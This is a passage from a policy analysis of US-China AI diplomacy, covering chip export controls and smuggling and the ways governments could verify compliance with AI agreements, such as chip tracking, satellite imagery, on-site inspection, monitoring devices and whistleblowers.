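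The other objection is that controls push China towards computing power that outsiders cannot see. Nvidia's open sales leave a record of the buyer, while a smuggled chip has a false record or none. In late 2024, according to iNews24, BIS inspectors visited a Malaysian site belonging to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. They found powerful chips still in their boxes instead of in servers. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with his company's chips inside. Huang has long argued that the controls also help Chinese competitors. If Huawei supplies China's data centres, foreigners will have no sales records, and any monitoring device in the chips would need Beijing's consent.

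This objection is weaker than it appears. China set out to make its own chips in a 2015 industrial plan, years before the 2022 controls, and it did not slow its domestic programme when Washington allowed it to buy H200s. Perhaps Beijing doubted that this access would last, which would be reasonable after the reversals of 2025. But lifting the controls now would probably not persuade China to depend on Nvidia again, and it would give China more compute to monitor under any agreement.

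### What happened after earlier restrictions

Past restrictions offer a rough test of the two arguments. BIS tightened the chip rules on 17 October 2023, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks later. Xi agreed in Washington to the AI dialogue and the incident channel sixteen days after the distillation advisory of September 2026. China extended its suspension of the gallium ban eight days after BIS released the November rule.

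In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials turned a discussion of AI safety into one about export controls. The disputes may also have delayed the November session of the AI dialogue. But chip controls have not prevented agreements that required little of China. Nobody has formally proposed limits on compute, so there is no similar record of how chip controls would affect an agreement on them.

China's restraint since November may have more to do with Trump than with AI. Alicia García Herrero, the Natixis economist, told NDTV that "Trump is Xi's best option", because Beijing knows that other parts of the US government want tighter controls. She expects Chinese officials to lobby the friendlier members of his team before Miami and to avoid bringing back the rare earth controls, because doing so would destroy the truce. If she is right, Beijing has a reason to keep the AI dialogue going while Trump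 is in office, even if it expects little from the talks.

The disputes could still damage the lighter commitments by making it risky for China to share information. A Chinese company that reported an accident with one of its models might have to say which chips it had used and where. If some of them were smuggled, or rented from a data centre without a licence, the report would give BIS grounds to put the company on the Entity List. Chinese officials would have a similar worry about sharing test results that revealed signs of distillation. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing not to use incident reports or test results to enforce their trade rules, but the White House and the Chinese Foreign Ministry did not mention such a protection when they announced the channel in September.

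## Could each side check that the other complied?

Protecting companies from trade penalties would make it safer for them to report accidents honestly, but it would not show the other government that they had done so. That requires verification, which is how each party checks that the others are keeping an agreement. A warning line needs very little verification, while a limit on training needs more than anyone can do today.

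### What someone would have to observe

If the two governments promise to warn each other about incidents, each mainly needs to check whether the other has kept quiet about a serious one. At present, a government might be quiet because it doesn't know about the incident. No US federal law makes AI developers tell the government about safety incidents, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, and the accord that technology executives signed in September sets no deadlines for reporting them. A June 2026 executive order began a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, but Asia Society notes that taking part is voluntary. Chinese regulators have more power over companies, but several agencies share it, and many of the best specialists work in institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs. Until both governments have reporting rules, neither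 can easily tell whether the other is hiding an incident or doesn't know about it.

Shared test methods are easier to check because the country that receives them can try them. Anyone can download an open model and test its safeguards against biological misuse. But with a closed model, a company could show inspectors a safer version than the one it uses.

Promises about military AI are nearly impossible to check from outside. A satellite cannot show whether an officer or a program approved a strike, and a software update could take the officer out of the decision overnight. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) rated the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" at the time and still limited after five years of serious work. They also thought nobody could yet verify rules on what data centres compute, such as a limit on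 training, but that five years of work could make this possible.

To check a limit on training, inspectors need to know how many AI chips there are, where they are and what they are running. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, identifies computing power as one of the most promising things to check. Chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than data or algorithms. Baker, Kulp and colleagues write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that inspectors have to confirm both that declared data centres are doing what their owners claim and that there are no undeclared ones.

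### Counting chips from the factory to the data centre

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all the processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this makes it feasible to follow every new chip from the factory through packaging to a monitored data centre. If the tracking failed, the members of an agreement could stop production altogether.

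Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies or to owners Epoch couldn't identify. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is, and Epoch had located only 15 percent of the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* described the question in its title as still unanswered in April 2026.

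Counts of chips at the factory can also be wrong. CNAS (2026) reports that Huawei probably used another company, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC. China also makes AI chips at home, and foreign inspectors could count those only if Beijing let them into the plants.

Chips can help show where they are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which replies with a cryptographically provable identity. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a quick reply means the chip is nearby. Nvidia's location tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of Epoch's total, and on 30 November the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and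 tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

Congress may soon go further. The Chip Security Act would require a way to establish where exported chips are, and congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, Eastland reported on 4 December in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Companies could comply through inspections, sworn statements or location signals. The American chip industry's association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the act, said Nvidia had told him privately that it could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Location signals would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip.

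The bill is meant to enforce export controls, but an agreement could use the same technology. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. A location signal only shows where the chip is. A full register of locations would also expose military data centres and give each country a list of buildings to attack in the other.

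### Satellite pictures and electricity use

Satellites are the best way to look for large undeclared sites, and a country can use them without the other's permission. Cooling equipment is the easiest thing to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a site might cover only 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers is unusual on a building that small. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks much more ordinary, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

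Electricity records have a similar limit. Only about 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to look at each one. But millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a site with 100 chips. Foreigners would also have to get the records from the local power company, which in China usually belongs to the state. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if a government hid it.

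Whether that matters depends on the limit. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would take about three days to break the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, which is 10^24 operations for one training run. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10^27, which the same site would need about eight years to reach. Satellites might therefore be good enough for checking compliance with the looser limit but of little use for the strict one. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so governments would have to keep lowering a loose limit to get the same protection.

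Satellite pictures reveal few new secrets, since both countries already take them. Electricity records could reveal more, including when a laboratory runs its big experiments and how often its equipment fails.

### Inspectors on site

Inspectors could start by monitoring everything that enters or leaves a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, proposes that both sides do this, with cameras inside to show whether anyone adds, removes or alters chips. They rate gate monitoring as highly feasible within two years. Soviet and American inspectors monitored the gates of each other's missile factories from 1988, under a treaty on medium-range missiles. The Soviets lived beside a rocket factory in Magna, Utah, and the Americans lived beside one in Votkinsk.

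Inspectors can also confirm that the power is off, so at a known site a complete shutdown is easier to check than a rule that allows only some kinds of computing. A rack of chips looks much the same whatever it is doing. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, compares monitoring sites that keep running to the round-the-clock surveillance that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses at nuclear plants.

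For undeclared sites, each side would need the right to demand an inspection wherever it had good reason to suspect a violation. Governments find this much harder to accept. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Each government chose its number based on how much doubt it could accept, not on a technical calculation. The Partial Test Ban Treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

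An inspector in a data centre could learn how quickly a country can gather computing power, which sites do intelligence or military work, and how a leading company organises its training. The article proposes that the inspected country should be able to see exactly what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. It is still unclear whether any system can do this against a determined rival. Harack and colleagues recommend the simpler precaution of building AI data centres away from military equipment, so that a later inspection would reveal less.

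### Monitoring devices and records of training

The next step is to find out what the chips are computing without sending someone to read the code. Some of the best AI chips already have confidential computing, which lets them prove which program they ran while keeping the data hidden from outsiders. Harack and colleagues see great promise in these existing features but doubt that new ones would help soon, because designing them and replacing enough of the old chips would take several years. Nobody can examine every part of a finished chip without destroying it, so the other country could never be sure what else was inside.

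China already worries about back doors in American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20 chip, after American politicians had called for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia said its chips had no back doors. Americans would presumably be just as suspicious of a monitoring feature designed by Huawei.

Separate devices avoid much of this problem. Network taps copy the traffic between chips, and power sensors show how hard the chips are working. Older factories could make these devices, both countries could take samples apart, and technicians could attach the devices to chips already in use. Harack and colleagues think this might take as little as several months of focused effort, but Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around both built-in and separate devices until researchers make substantial progress.

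Trials of verification equipment have begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A start-up called Lucid Computing is testing devices on racks of H100 servers while a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo builds such equipment, so it has a financial interest in the idea. Both trials are also far smaller in scale than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

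With devices like these, inspectors could check a record of a training run in four steps:

1. During training, the equipment regularly produces a short cryptographic fingerprint of the model, the code and the data.
2. The developer later supplies the full files. If anyone has changed them, they no longer match the fingerprints.
3. A data centre that both countries have built and guard together repeats a few randomly chosen stretches of the run, without showing either side the files.
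4. Inspectors compare the results, and check that the declared work accounts for all the computing that the sensors recorded.

A secure shared data centre would protect most trade secrets, but no two rivals are known to have built one. A dishonest developer might also prepare files that pass a partial check, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. The records also don't cover undeclared chips.

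Domestic rules are only a start toward verification. Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public AI service, according to the analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. But neither Chinese nor American law gives outside evaluators a continuing right to watch a model during training, though Amodei has proposed such a right in the US.

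### Employees and intelligence agencies

A secret AI project needs engineers, technicians and electricians, any of whom might reveal it. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so governments could start them almost at once. But according to Baker and colleagues, nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

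Whistleblowers matter most if a cheater spreads AI training over many small sites. MIRI found that its own draft treaty did not deal with this well enough, so it tightened the definition of the sites that owners must register. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), MIRI now expects such an operation to need tens of thousands of small sites, all visited by technicians. MIRI thinks it would be impossible to guarantee that none of those people reported it. That seems right in the United States. An engineer in China would take a much bigger risk by reporting, so whistleblowing would probably expose American cheating more easily than Chinese cheating.

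Intelligence agencies can look for hidden projects without anyone's consent. But publishing the evidence may reveal a source, and if an agency keeps it secret, other countries have to take its word. A country that detects cheating this way may prefer to say nothing to protect its source, which lets the cheating continue.

### How likely detection has to be

None of these methods would catch every violation, but they might not have to. A simple model shows how good the checks need to be. Suppose that secret cheating would gain a country G, that getting caught would cost it L, and that p is its chance of being caught in time. On average, cheating pays when

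(1 − p) × G > p × L

To deter cheating, p therefore has to be above G ÷ (G + L). The numbers in this table are invented.

| What the cheater expects | Gain (G) | Loss if caught (L) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small advantage | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| A decisive lead in AI | 100 | 30 | 77% |
| The same lead, but also harm of 80 from an unsafe system | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| The same lead without the harm, but a much larger penalty | 100 | 300 | 25% |

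The third row shows that belief in the danger can partly replace good checks. A government that expected harm of 100 or more would have no reason to cheat. China's leaders don't seem nearly that worried, so for now an agreement would have to rely more on detection and penalties.

Several weak methods can also add up to a strong one. If six methods each had an independent 20 percent chance of exposing a project, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 74 percent. Baker and colleagues want largely independent methods for roughly this reason. In practice, the methods would often fail together. A site hidden inside an ordinary factory, for example, could escape satellites, power monitoring and inspectors at the same time.

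The model doesn't account for leaders who might misjudge the odds, or who might cheat because they fear that the other side already is. The penalty also depends on someone being willing to impose it, and that willingness has often been missing in earlier agreements. War on the Rocks suggests that governments should agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be. The model also leaves out false alarms. Sensitive checks would produce some, and a false accusation could wreck an agreement that both sides were keeping.

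The third row has a problem too. The harm only discourages cheating if the country can avoid it by complying. Leaders who thought a rival would build the dangerous system anyway would expect to suffer the harm whether or not they complied, and might prefer to build the system first.

### Whether enough can be verified

David Sacks claims that the United States cannot verify Chinese promises on AI. That is close to the truth for a training limit that started tomorrow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares verification tools and finds that most of the tools best suited to checking a treaty still need research, while those already in use would be of limited help. But Sacks's claim is much too broad for other commitments, and it is too pessimistic about large data centres, because satellites can find them and inspectors can watch them being switched off.

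The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite view in Plan A, its proposal for a US-China deal. It estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The countries would then move the chips to licensed data centres that each side could audit. The monitoring technology for this would take one or two years to get ready. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised the plan in August, put the initial hardware cost in the single-digit billions and the extra cost of each new data centre at perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent.

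This estimate is much higher than the share of chips that Epoch has traced, partly because it assumes that governments would have Nvidia's and TSMC's customer records, while Epoch had to work mainly from public information. The estimate also assumes that both governments want to find the chips, but a government that meant to cheat would hide some.

Even accounting for 98.5 percent of the chips in Epoch's total of 20.2 million would leave about 300,000 missing. They would probably have many owners, but a government might gather enough of them for a serious project. Under a complete halt, that project would be the only one moving forward. If the declared projects continued more slowly with nearly all the chips, a hidden one would have trouble keeping up, as Rodriguez and Cox argue. The same imperfect checks could therefore be good enough for a slowdown but too weak for a halt.

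War on the Rocks discusses an agreement that would require less than either. Each country would declare its large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, but could make them as large as it liked. A country would gain less by breaking this rule, because it could do the same training openly. The rule would still give both countries some warning of a big advance. But a government that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to agree.

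### Chinese attitudes to inspection

China has accepted a fair amount of foreign inspection, mostly by international bodies at declared civilian sites. The IAEA inspects some of its nuclear facilities alongside two Chinese agencies. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China chose which facilities to offer, and its weapons sites are not among them. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, suggests the IAEA arrangement as a precedent for AI, even though Chinese regulators are not independent of the Party. Inspectors have also made hundreds of visits to Chinese chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China ratified in 1997.

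China has been much less willing to let others choose the site. In the 1996 talks on the nuclear test ban, it held out until negotiators agreed that an on-site inspection would need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council. It also objected to using other countries' intelligence as grounds for an inspection. In July 2021 it rejected a World Health Organization plan to investigate the origins of Covid-19 that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

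A 1993 incident helps explain the suspicion. The United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China eventually let Saudi officials and American experts search the ship in a Saudi port. They found none, but the United States refused to apologise. China would probably want an AI agreement to specify what happens when an accusation turns out to be wrong.

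The United States has refused inspections as well. In 2001 it rejected a draft system for checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons, partly to protect the secrets of American companies. Many Americans would surely object to Chinese inspectors at an OpenAI data centre.

Some Chinese specialists now argue for verification in AI. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University writes that the usual advice to build trust first and cooperate afterwards has the order wrong. She notes that Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and on-site inspections because the two sides did not trust each other. She wants checks on AI to be continuous, independent and jointly designed. In November, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published a study of what the United States and China could verify together. *US-China Verification of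 Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) calls for more research and testing before anyone settles on practical arrangements.

These are scholars' views, and the Chinese government has not endorsed inspection of its AI data centres. Even Cai Cuihong's conditions for cooperation rule out intrusive audits. A jointly built device that only reported whether a training run broke the limit would come closer to meeting those conditions than an American inspector with access to the files.

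China has let Americans read sensitive company files before, under economic pressure. For more than a decade it kept US regulators from inspecting the accounting firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York. Congress passed a law in 2020 that would have removed those companies from American stock exchanges if the refusals continued. China agreed to inspections in Hong Kong in August 2022, and by December the regulators reported that they had seen everything they asked for. Chip licences could give Washington similar leverage to get China to accept checks on AI training, if it were willing to bargain with them.
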